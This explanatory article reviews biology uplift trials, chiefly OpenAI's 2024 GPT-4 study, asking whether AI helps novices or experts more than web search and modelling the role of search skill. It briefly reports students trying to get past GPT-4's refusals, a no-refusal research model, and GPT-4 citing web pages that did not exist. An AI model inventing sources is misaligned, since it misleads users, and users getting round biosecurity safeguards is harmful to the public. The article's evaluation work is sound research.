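# Does AI help novices more than experts when both can search the internet? Domain expertise and search skill in biology uplift trials

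## The question and the terms it uses

A biology uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on biological tasks. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks range from answering written questions about virology to growing cells at a laboratory bench. AI companies, governments and research groups are interested in uplift mainly because a model that helps people do biology might also help someone misuse it, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies in any field. Biology was the most common subject, accounting for six of the 16 studies they discussed.

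Some participants in biology uplift trials have a PhD and years of laboratory experience, while others have taken a single university course. Averaging their results gives one figure for uplift, or how much AI helps, and that figure may not be accurate for either group. The question is therefore whether uplift depends on how much people already know about biology and how well they can search the web.

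### Why the comparison is with the web

People without a chatbot still have search engines, online textbooks, research papers and instructional videos. A model that repeats what a competent search would find saves some time but adds little capability, so researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the web.

The design of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is based on this reasoning. Earlier work had shown that models could produce sensitive biological information when prompted, but not whether users could have found the same information without a model. Often they could have, as the research team found more of this information online than they had expected.

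Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) likewise compares models with the internet because it is the "most easily accessible alternative". According to the post, much of what the internet offers is contradictory or misleading, and a web page cannot respond when its reader gets stuck. It suggests that a good enough model could steer a user to reliable information, explain the practical know-how that written methods leave out, and interpret results as they come in. An experienced biologist may need less of that help, or may be better able to use it.

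The web is an awkward baseline because it keeps changing. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a comparison group always has some technology available; programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, that these summaries and other AI-written pages can expose the comparison group to the generative AI it is supposed to lack. "Internet-only" therefore means the web without generative AI, which few people still browse and which trial organisers have to construct.

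### Two arms and random assignment

The simplest trial has two groups, or arms. The internet-only arm is allowed to search the web but not to use generative AI. The AI arm can use both the web and an AI model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by the research organisation Active Site, which gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. The 76 people in the internet-only arm could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and video sites. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging, because help from other people would also have distorted the comparison. Firewalls on the network and the study's laptops blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in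 the AI arm had the web plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In exit surveys, four members of the internet-only arm said they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

Participants were randomly assigned to the arms. If they had chosen for themselves, the keenest chatbot users would have gone into the AI arm, and the results would have reflected their keenness as well as the model's effect. Random assignment tends to even out knowledge, motivation and patience between the arms, as well as traits that nobody thought to measure. A difference between the arms that is too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the AI.

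Researchers can randomly assign access to a model but not expertise, so a trial that compares novices with experts has to recruit both and randomise within each group. OpenAI did this with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students, assigning half of each group to each arm. This allows a fair estimate of the uplift within each group. The difference between the two uplifts is harder to attribute to expertise, because PhD biologists also differ from students in age, working habits and familiarity with AI, and any of these could explain why one group gained more.

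### What exactly is being asked

The question is whether the gap between the two arms is larger for novices than for experts. People easily confuse this with whether experts score higher overall, which they usually do. The invented scores below, out of ten, show how the two questions differ.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 5 |
| Experts | 6 | 7 |

Each row shows one group's uplift, which is two points for novices and one for experts. Experts score higher than novices in both columns, but AI helps novices more. The interaction effect is the difference between the two uplifts, here one point in the novices' favour. It is also the amount by which AI narrows the experts' lead, from three points without the model to two with it.

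Now suppose that experts with AI had scored 9 instead of 7. Their uplift would be three points, so AI would help experts more, and their lead over novices would grow from three points to four, even though the novices' scores stayed the same. The closest real result is OpenAI's, in which PhD biologists gained more accuracy than students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

Answering the question requires data for all four cells of the table, and many studies fill only three. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with and without AI on sets of biology problems. Four of those sets also had scores from experts who worked without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of the four. This compares the top right cell with the bottom left, so it shows how far a novice can get with a model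 but not how much the same experts would have gained from it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI makes people better at a task. It prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. The objection to "uplift" is fair, because a model that gives confident wrong answers can leave its users worse off than a search engine would have, and the harm may differ between novices and experts.

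### Three different skills

"Novice" and "expert" in these trials normally refer to domain expertise, meaning what a participant already knows and can do in the relevant biology. Researchers define the terms differently. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. The students in OpenAI's trial had taken at least one university biology course, and the experts had a PhD and professional laboratory experience.

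Search skill is the ability to find, judge and combine information with ordinary web search. AI-use skill is the ability to get good answers from a model and to notice bad ones. Participants in both arms search the web, so good searchers raise the internet-only score that the AI arm must exceed to show uplift. AI-use skill helps only the AI arm, so more of it can only increase the uplift.

A virologist with twenty years of lab experience who has hardly ever used a chatbot has high domain expertise but probably low AI-use skill. She would have been typical of OpenAI's expert group, in which very few people used language models every day, compared with about half of the students. If experts like her gain little from a model, the reason may be their unfamiliarity with the tool rather than their knowledge of biology. OpenAI found no effect of earlier language model use on accuracy, but the groups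 were too small to settle the matter, and frequent users of chatbots don't necessarily use them well.

There is good evidence that AI-use skill is scarce. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using models, so the novices were failing to obtain or use some of the good answers the models could give. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret pictures and a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show them. All of them had received four hours of training in using LLMs. Luca Righetti, who was a senior author on that trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such a trial measures both what the model can do and what people can do with it.

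A participant's skill at using AI may depend partly on her domain expertise. Noticing a bad answer about biology takes some knowledge of biology, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete response, or to know what to ask next. This dependence makes it hard to attribute a result to one skill or the other.

### Some statistical vocabulary

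A moderator is a characteristic of participants that the size of the uplift depends on. Domain expertise is a moderator in the table above, because the uplift is two points for novices and one for experts. A characteristic can strongly affect scores without being a moderator. If both groups had gained two points, experts would have been three points ahead in each arm, but the uplift would not have depended on expertise.

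A pooled estimate is the average uplift across all participants. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the table gives a pooled estimate of 1.5 points, which matches neither group's uplift. With nine novices for every expert, it gives 1.9. The pooled estimate therefore depends on the mix of participants as well as on the model's effect. A subgroup estimate is the uplift within one kind of participant, such as the two points for novices. It is more useful but less certain, because it is based on fewer people. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, but only 25 in each group once they were split by expertise and then by arm.

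The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score is from the average. A gain of one point is large if most people score within half a point of each other, and small if their scores commonly differ by five. Researchers often divide an uplift by the standard deviation to compare results from tests with different scales. For example, a one-point uplift on a test with a standard deviation of two is half a standard deviation.

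Every trial tests a limited number of people, so its estimate would differ somewhat if someone repeated it. A confidence interval gives a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. The most common is the 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only arm. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A finding of "no significant difference" with an interval that wide does not show that AI makes no difference.

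When a task has only two outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. Suppose 20 of 40 people succeed with the internet alone, so the odds are 20 to 20, or 1. With AI, 30 of 40 succeed, so the odds are 30 to 10, or 3. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, which is 3 in this example. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the arms. The number of successes rose by only half, from 20 to 30, though an odds ratio of 3 is easily misread as three times as many successes.

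### Whose capability changes

If novices gain most, AI increases the number of people who can do a given piece of biology, whereas if experts gain most, that number stays about the same but already capable people can do more. These outcomes call for different precautions, and company policies mostly address help to novices. Anthropic, for instance, put extra protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific backgrounds.

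The answer also affects whom a trial should recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, limited its biology groups to people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. It gives two reasons for excluding experts. The first is that experts are already capable, so including them would mix existing skill with the effect of AI and inflate the result. This does not hold for a randomised trial, where experts' existing skill raises the scores of both arms and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The second is that, under safety policies, the question is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. That is a sound reading of the policies, but a trial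 that excludes experts cannot show whether they gain more than novices.

McCaslin and colleagues are more cautious. They observe that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user, that nobody fully understands which ones matter, and that a trial's participants should therefore resemble the people it is meant to inform decisions about. Righetti, in the post for METR, notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, but he urges researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now. The trials by Hong, Zhang and Gupta and their colleagues have all put only non-experts in the AI arm, so the bottom right cell of the table has the least evidence behind it.

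## OpenAI's 2024 study of PhD biologists and students

When OpenAI published its study on 31 January 2024, hardly anyone had tried to measure uplift in biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies. In 2023, researchers tested how far chatbots could help a few small teams of students with no scientific training plan a biological attack, but had no comparison group using the web. The research organisation RAND then included such a group in a study of 45 people working in teams, and found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams without one. OpenAI recruited more than twice as many people, had them work alone, and reported results separately for trained biologists and students, which makes its study the obvious place to look for evidence on who gains more.

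The study's participants used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run data analysis, because OpenAI had switched those tools off for security reasons. The size of the uplift is therefore weak evidence about current models. The design is still relevant, though, because few later trials have given a model to both experts and non-experts.

### How the study worked

OpenAI randomly assigned 25 of the 50 PhD biologists and 25 of the 50 students to each arm. It required all participants to pass a criminal background check and gave them some training in how to prompt a language model and what mistakes to expect.

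Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody would come away with a complete plan. Participants attempted all five in random order, so that practice would not favour any one task. They gave written answers, so the study measured access to information and not laboratory skill.

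The live, supervised sessions lasted up to five hours. People in the internet-only arm could be disqualified for using generative AI. People in the AI arm could use whichever sources they found most helpful, so they could ignore the model.

OpenAI recorded five outcomes. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer included all the key steps. Completeness measured whether it also included the practical details needed to carry out those steps, and innovation measured whether it contained new approaches. The other two were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty. A virologist from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used a model. A second outside expert confirmed the grades, and the team checked them again with an automated grader.

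One scoring rule complicates the comparison between experts and students. Participants who missed an early step received no accuracy points for later steps that depended on it, because in reality the failure would have stopped them. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

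This rule could make experts appear to gain more from AI than they do. If a biologist knows the later steps of a task but forgets an early one, a reminder from the model gets her the points for the whole sequence, while a student who gets the same reminder but doesn't know the later steps gets points for only one step.

### What OpenAI found

Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts' accuracy gain was 0.63 points larger than the students', but this difference is very uncertain because each average comes from only 25 people.

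The model had little effect on the other three outcomes. Innovation scores were low in both arms, perhaps because participants stuck to well-known techniques that they expected to work. The model did not change how difficult participants found the tasks and, surprisingly, did not save them time. Tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average, and 98 of the 100 participants finished all five within the session.

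The gain in completeness is the harder of the two to interpret. OpenAI noticed that people with the model wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and suggested that this may reflect a difference in what people write down. Someone searching the web may find a detail and think it important but still leave it out, whereas a language model tends to write everything out at length.

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple testing. Researchers make such corrections because running many tests will probably produce a few positive results by luck. With five tasks and two groups, the study had ten comparisons for accuracy alone. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.5% for ten tests. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy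 would have been significant without the correction, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that the company should not have applied it.

On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts who had only the web. The students had only a small gap to close, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 can replace a doctorate. Their average gain from GPT-4 was 0.25 points per task, or 1.25 points over all five tasks. Unless GPT-4 made them noticeably worse at other tasks, the experts' lead over students without it was no more than about 1.25 points on those two tasks combined, each scored out of ten.

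OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, reasoning that a nearly perfect answer is worrying too. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, so those thresholds were of little use.

On the formulation task, one of the 25 experts in the internet-only arm reached the threshold, compared with four of the 25 in the AI arm, according to the table that Marcus reprints. Marcus describes this as a fourfold increase and calls for a larger study to follow it up. But the counts are so small that luck could easily have produced the same split. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have reached the threshold in either arm, random assignment would still have put four or all five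 of them in the AI arm about 17% of the time.

### Why expertise may not explain the experts' larger gain

The biologists may have gained more because they knew more biology, but this study cannot show that, because the two groups differed in much more than their knowledge of biology. A reader commenting on Marcus's article did credit the biologists' knowledge, comparing the result with programming and arguing that users have to bring the understanding themselves because the model has none.

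| | PhD biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the AI arm | Research-only GPT-4, which answered risky questions directly | Standard GPT-4, which could refuse |
| Supervision | In person at a secure site, with phones taken away | Live, but without the on-site monitoring |
| Used language models every day | Very few | About half |
| Conversations containing a refusal | 3 (about 1%) | 30 (about 10%) |

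The most serious problem with comparing the two groups is that they used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered biologically risky questions without refusing. It considered this version too sensitive for anyone but vetted experts at a secure site, so the students used a standard version with the normal safeguards. The experts' 0.88-point gain and the students' 0.25-point gain therefore come from different models. No experts used the standard version and no students used the special one, so the study can't separate the effect of the user from the effect of the model.

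It is hard to tell how much the refusals held students back. The counts in the table come from an automatic search for the wording of refusals. When OpenAI had GPT-4 classify the responses, it found refusals or errors in 28 responses to students and 17 to experts. Students received ten times as many as experts by the first method but less than twice as many by the second. Both counts include a few technical faults, such as lost connections. By either count, most of the students' exchanges contained no refusal.

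Counting refusals probably understates how much they lowered the students' scores. OpenAI observed that people with the standard model spent a good deal of time trying to get past its safeguards instead of working on the task. Some students may also have stopped asking certain kinds of question after one or two refusals, and the count would not include the questions they never asked.

OpenAI read a sample of ten responses from each group and found that the research version also produced longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more numbers, and more readily cited web pages, some of which did not exist. Longer, more detailed answers could have raised completeness scores regardless of the user's expertise. In the same sample, experts asked more detailed questions than students did. This is the best hint in the study that domain expertise helps people use a model, but it comes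 from a handful of conversations, and the experts were using the research version, which answered more readily.

The students' greater familiarity with chatbots should have given them an advantage. OpenAI worried about this and argued that the research version made up for the experts' inexperience with chatbots, because they didn't need to know how to deal with refusals. Giving experts that version is a reasonable way to find out how much a capable model could help them, but it doesn't make the groups comparable, since nobody knows whether it helped the experts more or less than their inexperience held them back.

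Supervision was the same for both arms within each group, so most of its effects should cancel out, except for its effect on cheating. If some students in the internet-only arm had secretly used a chatbot, their scores would have risen and the students' uplift would have looked smaller than it was. This was less likely among the experts, because a proctor watched their screens in person. OpenAI reports no cheating, but a few participants in the later trial by Hong and colleagues admitted to it.

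The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. Peppin and colleagues list them as undergraduates in their table of studies, but OpenAI warns that they probably do not represent undergraduate-level knowledge. The study may therefore have compared PhD biologists with people who were already partway to becoming biologists. If expertise affects uplift, a narrow gap in expertise would make the effect look smaller than it is, whereas the difference in models would make the experts' advantage look larger.

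OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, citing the make-up of the student group. It interprets the results only as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. Citing 0.88 and 0.25 as evidence that AI helps experts more therefore goes beyond OpenAI's own conclusions.

### What the study recorded about searching

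OpenAI logged the web pages participants visited and the messages they sent to GPT-4. Both experts and students visited fewer pages per question when they had GPT-4, so the model replaced some of their searching. Students seemed to send it more messages than experts did. This fits their greater familiarity with chatbots, but some of the extra messages may have been retries after a refusal.

A small but noticeable share of people in the AI arm never used the model, and others used only the model and visited no websites. OpenAI kept them all in the analysis because real users can also choose whether to use a tool. The reported uplift is therefore the effect of being offered GPT-4, not of using it. If experts and students ignored the model at different rates, part of the difference between their gains would come from that choice rather than from how much the model helped those who used it.

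These logs record how much people searched but not how well. Someone who visited ten pages could have been checking a good answer against several sources, or could have been lost. A skilled searcher might find what she needed on the second page and stop. People with GPT-4 also searched less, so page counts in the AI arm depend partly on the model and cannot measure the skill participants arrived with. OpenAI reported no measure of search skill, so the study cannot show whether good searchers gained less from GPT-4 than poor ones.

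### Experts who barely beat students

Soon after publication, some readers noticed that experts scored little better than students when both had only the web. They found this odd because they expected a PhD and years in the laboratory to help a lot with biology tasks. A test that hardly separates experts from students may not measure the kind of expertise that matters, so the near-tie also affects what the study can show about uplift.

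Search skill, which OpenAI did not measure, may have affected internet-only scores more than biological expertise did. Participants had to find and assemble written information, much of it online, so a patient student who searched well could have done nearly as well as a biologist. Written answers would also have given experts little chance to show practical experience, such as recognising when a culture looks wrong.

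Another possibility is that the experts' knowledge did not match the tasks. Someone with a doctorate in plant genetics may know little more about a particular virus than a well-read student does, and OpenAI did not require experience with the agents or methods in the tasks. Since each task concerned a different agent and process, even a specialist would probably have had relevant expertise for only one or two of them.

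The similarity could also come from the students' unexpected experience, or from the scoring rule, which can give a knowledgeable person with one early gap the same mark as someone who knows nothing. With 25 people in each internet-only group, chance alone could hide a moderate lead.

If the tasks mainly tested searching, the experts' larger gain is weak evidence about the role of biology knowledge. If the experts had the wrong specialisms, a study of virologists working on virology might give a quite different result. Expertise may also add little to a web search but a lot to a conversation with a model, in which case experts could score about the same as students with the internet alone but higher with a model. The experts asked more detailed questions, which fits this idea but also fits the simpler explanation that their model was more forthcoming.

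Individual scores would help narrow down these possibilities. An outside researcher could use them to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two gains, check whether a few people account for most of the experts' improvement, and compare page visits with scores in the internet-only arm. OpenAI wrote that raw data were available in the appendix, but in a copy of the web page stored on 17 June 2026, the appendix's heading for data downloads has no files under it. The files may still be available elsewhere.

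### The follow-up with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for the company's next major model, describes a second experiment that could have settled some of these questions. Gryphon Scientific again helped design questions covering the same five stages. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. If both groups had access to both versions, as the description implies, the experiment removed the worst flaw in the earlier comparison.

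OpenAI reported the experiment in a single paragraph and a plot. The paragraph omits the scores, the numbers of participants, and whether people with GPT-4o could also search the web. If they could not, the experiment compared a chatbot with a search engine rather than measuring what a chatbot adds to one.

The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* gives approximate figures from the plot. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts scored 30–50% with the internet. The novices' gain is far larger than any in the first study, and with GPT-4o they scored higher than experts who had only the internet. But the post gives no figure for experts with GPT-4o, so the two groups' gains can't be compared. An online commentary on the system card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, calls it "puzzling" that novices continue to score similarly to experts. Novices and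 experts also had similar scores in the first study. If that were due to chance in groups of 25, it probably would not have recurred, so the tasks themselves are a more likely cause.

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* also points out that, a month after the GPT-4o report, OpenAI published a score of about 0% for GPT-4o answering long-form biology questions without a human user. If the questions were the same, then novices and the model did far better together than either did alone, and skill at using AI must have mattered a great deal. The post allows that OpenAI may instead have changed the questions or the grading in between.

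In later tests, OpenAI stopped comparing groups of people. Six biology experts answered questions with help from its o1 model over a week, and all six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered. These were their opinions, not a measurement of uplift, and no novices took part. In a separate test, graders compared o1's answers with experts' answers and judged o1's more accurate in 75% of comparisons.

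In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one model answered long-form questions on the same five stages, and another model, validated with a biosecurity expert's help, graded the answers. OpenAI had said in 2024 that studies with human participants were expensive and that each one exposed more people to hazardous information. Automated tests avoid both problems, but without human users they cannot show whether a novice or an expert would gain more.

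## How prior skill could raise or lower the benefit of AI

Participants in OpenAI's studies had to decide what to look for, find it, judge it and turn it into an answer. The benefit of AI could rise or fall with skill, because people get stuck at different steps and a model helps more with some steps than with others.

### A research task, step by step

In a hypothetical example, three people want to know why their tomato leaves have turned yellow between the veins. The expert is a plant biologist with ordinary search skills, the skilled searcher is a librarian who knows little about plants, and the novice has neither skill.

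The biologist knows to ask whether the old leaves or the young ones turned yellow first. Plants can move magnesium from old leaves to new growth but can hardly move iron, so magnesium deficiency usually shows first in old leaves and iron deficiency in young ones. The librarian would probably find this distinction after some reading. The novice asks why tomato leaves turn yellow and gets a long list of causes. She can learn from a model which details matter, though a vague question may produce the same long list.

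The next step is choosing search terms. The technical name for the symptom is interveinal chlorosis, and searching for it leads to much better pages. The biologist already knows the term, while the librarian knows to pick technical words out of the first results and search again. The novice may keep rewording her question. A model can turn a plain description into the technical term in seconds, which helps the novice a lot, saves the librarian a few minutes and does nothing for the biologist.

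To find sources, the biologist goes to journals and reference works she already trusts, the librarian limits her search to university websites, and the novice clicks on the first few results. A model with web access can search for them, but it may find different sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compares Google and Bing with six search engines built on LLMs. The LLM engines returned fewer sources, and 37% of the websites they used did not appear in the Google or Bing results. The novice may therefore see useful pages she would have missed, but she has fewer to compare. If a trial gives everyone the key paper, participants don't have to find sources, and good searchers lose much of their advantage.

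Each of them then has to judge what she has found. Many gardening sites recommend Epsom salts, which contain magnesium, for almost any yellow leaf. The biologist knows that magnesium will not fix an iron deficiency, and the librarian may notice that the site sells Epsom salts. The novice may trust the page because it looks professional. A model's answer can explain why the advice is doubtful, but the novice has to judge that answer too.

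Combining sources is harder. Tomatoes often lack iron because the soil is too alkaline for them to absorb the iron already in it, so adding more may not help much. One page may explain the symptom and another the soil chemistry, with neither mentioning the other. The biologist already knows the connection and the librarian can work it out given time, but the novice may stop at the first plausible answer. A model can give the whole explanation at once.

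Finally, users differ in how well they can catch mistakes. If an answer wrongly gives magnesium deficiency as the cause of yellowing that began in young leaves, the biologist will probably notice right away. The librarian could catch the error by checking a second source, but the novice has no particular reason to check. She can ask the model to review its answer, but it may repeat the error.

### Searching and subject knowledge are separate skills

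Research on human searchers supports distinguishing domain knowledge from search skill. *Web search behavior of internet experts and newbies* (Hölscher and Strube, 2000) compared the effects of web experience and knowledge of economics on searches about the introduction of the euro. Participants completed simulated search steps on a questionnaire as well as real searches, which the researchers logged (Hölscher, *Information Seeking on the World Wide Web*). People needed both kinds of expertise to search successfully, and each kind was linked to its own strategies. This suggests that a biologist who searches badly could score poorly in an internet-only arm despite her knowledge.

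Search experience may matter mostly for reaching the right website. *Differences between novice and experienced users in searching information* (2000) compared people with similar subject knowledge but different search experience on three 13-minute assignments. The experienced searchers located sites faster and more successfully but were no better at finding information within a site. If that still holds, a model that fetches the right page does the part of searching where experience helps most.

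In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) studied logs of real searches in medicine, finance, law and computer science. Experts wrote longer, more technical queries than non-experts and succeeded more often. The logs are much larger and more realistic evidence than a laboratory experiment, but the researchers identified experts by their visits to certain specialist websites, without testing their knowledge. People who know those websites may also be better searchers, so the logs cannot fully separate domain expertise from search skill.

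*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) is the clearest demonstration that scholars can lack search skill. Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two similarly named American organisations of paediatricians. One was the main professional body, with 64,000 members, and the other was a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

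All the fact-checkers chose the main body as more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the splinter group. On a two-point scale for their conclusions about the splinter group's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. The fact-checkers left the splinter group's page after about half a minute to find out what others wrote about it. Most historians stayed and read carefully, and seven of them commented on the article's list of references.

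In a second task, participants had to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. All the fact-checkers traced it to a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels, but only six historians and 40% of the students did. Some historians tried to search for the site's owner without success. One split the site's name into separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

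The historians were not experts in paediatrics or wage policy, so the study did not compare subject knowledge with search skill. It shows that years of academic research do not necessarily make someone good at searching the web, even if their work involves evaluating sources. Subject knowledge can also help. Wineburg and McGrew describe earlier research in which people who knew more about cars were better at finding errors in Wikipedia.

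### Why novices might gain more

AI may help novices more than experts because it substitutes for skills novices lack. In the tomato example, the model supplied the technical term, found the sources and connected them. The biologist could already do all of this, so the model could do little for her except save time.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker's output as depending on effort plus a term that combines skill with AI assistance. If skill and AI are perfect substitutes, that term is their sum, so three extra units of assistance add three units to it for everyone. When returns diminish, those units raise output more for someone who started with little skill. This assumes that people keep trying equally hard, which they may not.

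Aouad and colleagues cite studies of writing, coding and customer support that fit this pattern, with less skilled workers gaining more. They note that these studies mostly involved tasks the AI could do well. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but no experts used a model for comparison.

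AI may also benefit novices by helping them start tasks. In exploratory analyses of their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that models made it easier for novices to begin and helped them get further through procedures, although no more of them finished. An experienced biologist would rarely need help starting.

### Why experts might gain more

The opposite argument is that skill and AI are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. Aouad and colleagues also allow for this, for example by replacing the sum with the square root of the product of skill and assistance. If assistance rises from 1 to 4, the square root rises from 1 to 2 for someone with a skill of 1 and from 3 to 6 for someone with a skill of 9, so the more skilled person gains three times as much.

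One reason to expect this in biology is that experts ask better questions. The biologist would tell the model which leaves turned yellow first and what she knew about the soil, and would get a more specific answer. Hong and colleagues note that experts use technical terms when they write the questions for many biology benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, yet people often take the scores to show how useful a model would be to novices. A model that answers an expert's question correctly might do worse with a novice's version of it.

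There is weak evidence from ordinary chatbot use. In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand users' messages and the model's replies. According to The Decoder, the two estimates had a correlation above 0.92 across countries and across US states. But these estimates are averages over whole populations, and a reply that takes more education to understand is not necessarily more accurate.

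Experts can also make better use of an incomplete answer. If a model lists four possible causes of yellow leaves, a biologist may be able to rule out three by looking at the plant, which a novice could not do. Some tasks also need skills that a model cannot supply through a screen. For these tasks, better information may help an experienced laboratory worker more than a beginner who cannot carry out a correct plan.

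The time allowed may also matter. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research suggesting that AI narrows differences in skill when time is short, but benefits experts more when time is unlimited. If so, novices could gain more from AI on a 30-minute task, and experts could gain more on a 13-hour task.

### A simple model with numbers

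Both arguments can be right, depending on the task. To see how, suppose a person can succeed in two ways. She can find the answer by searching, with probability *s*. Or she can get a correct answer from the AI, with probability *a*, and recognise it as correct, with probability *r*. If these events are independent, her uplift is:

(1 − *s*) × *a* × *r*

The first term is the share of cases in which searching fails, which are the only cases where the AI can add something. The other two terms give the chance that the AI's help lets her succeed in those cases. Greater skill makes the first term smaller but usually makes *r* larger, so it has opposing effects on the uplift.

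The invented figures below assume that the AI gives a correct answer 80% of the time, whoever asks.

| Task | Novice: *s*, *r* | Novice uplift | Expert: *s*, *r* | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert can usually find the answer, and it is easy to recognise | 0.2, 0.7 | 45 points | 0.6, 0.9 | 29 points |
| Expert can usually find the answer, but a novice rarely recognises it | 0.2, 0.3 | 19 points | 0.6, 0.9 | 29 points |
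| Even the expert rarely finds the answer, but it is easy to recognise | 0.05, 0.7 | 53 points | 0.2, 0.9 | 58 points |

Novices gain more in the first row because they have more failures that the AI can correct. In the second row they have just as many failures, but they discard most of the correct answers they get. The third row has the same values of *r* as the first, but experts gain slightly more because the task is so hard to solve by searching that they also have plenty of room to improve.

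The first two rows differ only in the novices' *r*, their ability to recognise correct answers. Novices' searches fail twice as often as experts' in these rows (80% of the time against 40%), so novices benefit more from AI unless their *r* is half the experts' or lower. The quality of the AI doesn't affect this threshold as long as it is the same for both groups.

Search skill can also raise or lower the benefit of AI. Suppose the librarian succeeds half the time by searching and, like the novice in the second row, recognises a correct answer only 30% of the time. Her uplift is 12 points, compared with 19 for the novice. But if she is good at checking the AI's answers on the web and this raises her *r* to 0.7, her uplift is 28 points.

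There is some evidence that checking helps people judge AI answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers to general-knowledge questions. Some saw only the answers, some also saw three search results, and some ran a search themselves. Both groups with search results rated false answers as less accurate than the answers-only group did. Only those who ran their own search also rated true answers as more accurate, which is the closest equivalent of a higher *r*. The researchers had already typed a suitable query for them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more a good searcher gains than a poor one.

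### A peak in the middle

The largest benefit could go to people with moderate skill. Knowledge that helps someone find an answer often helps them recognise one too, so *s* and *r* may rise together. If they are equal, the uplift is *a* × *s* × (1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is 0.5. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, someone with an *s* of 0.5 gains 20 percentage points, while someone with an *s* of 0.1 or 0.9 gains only about 7.

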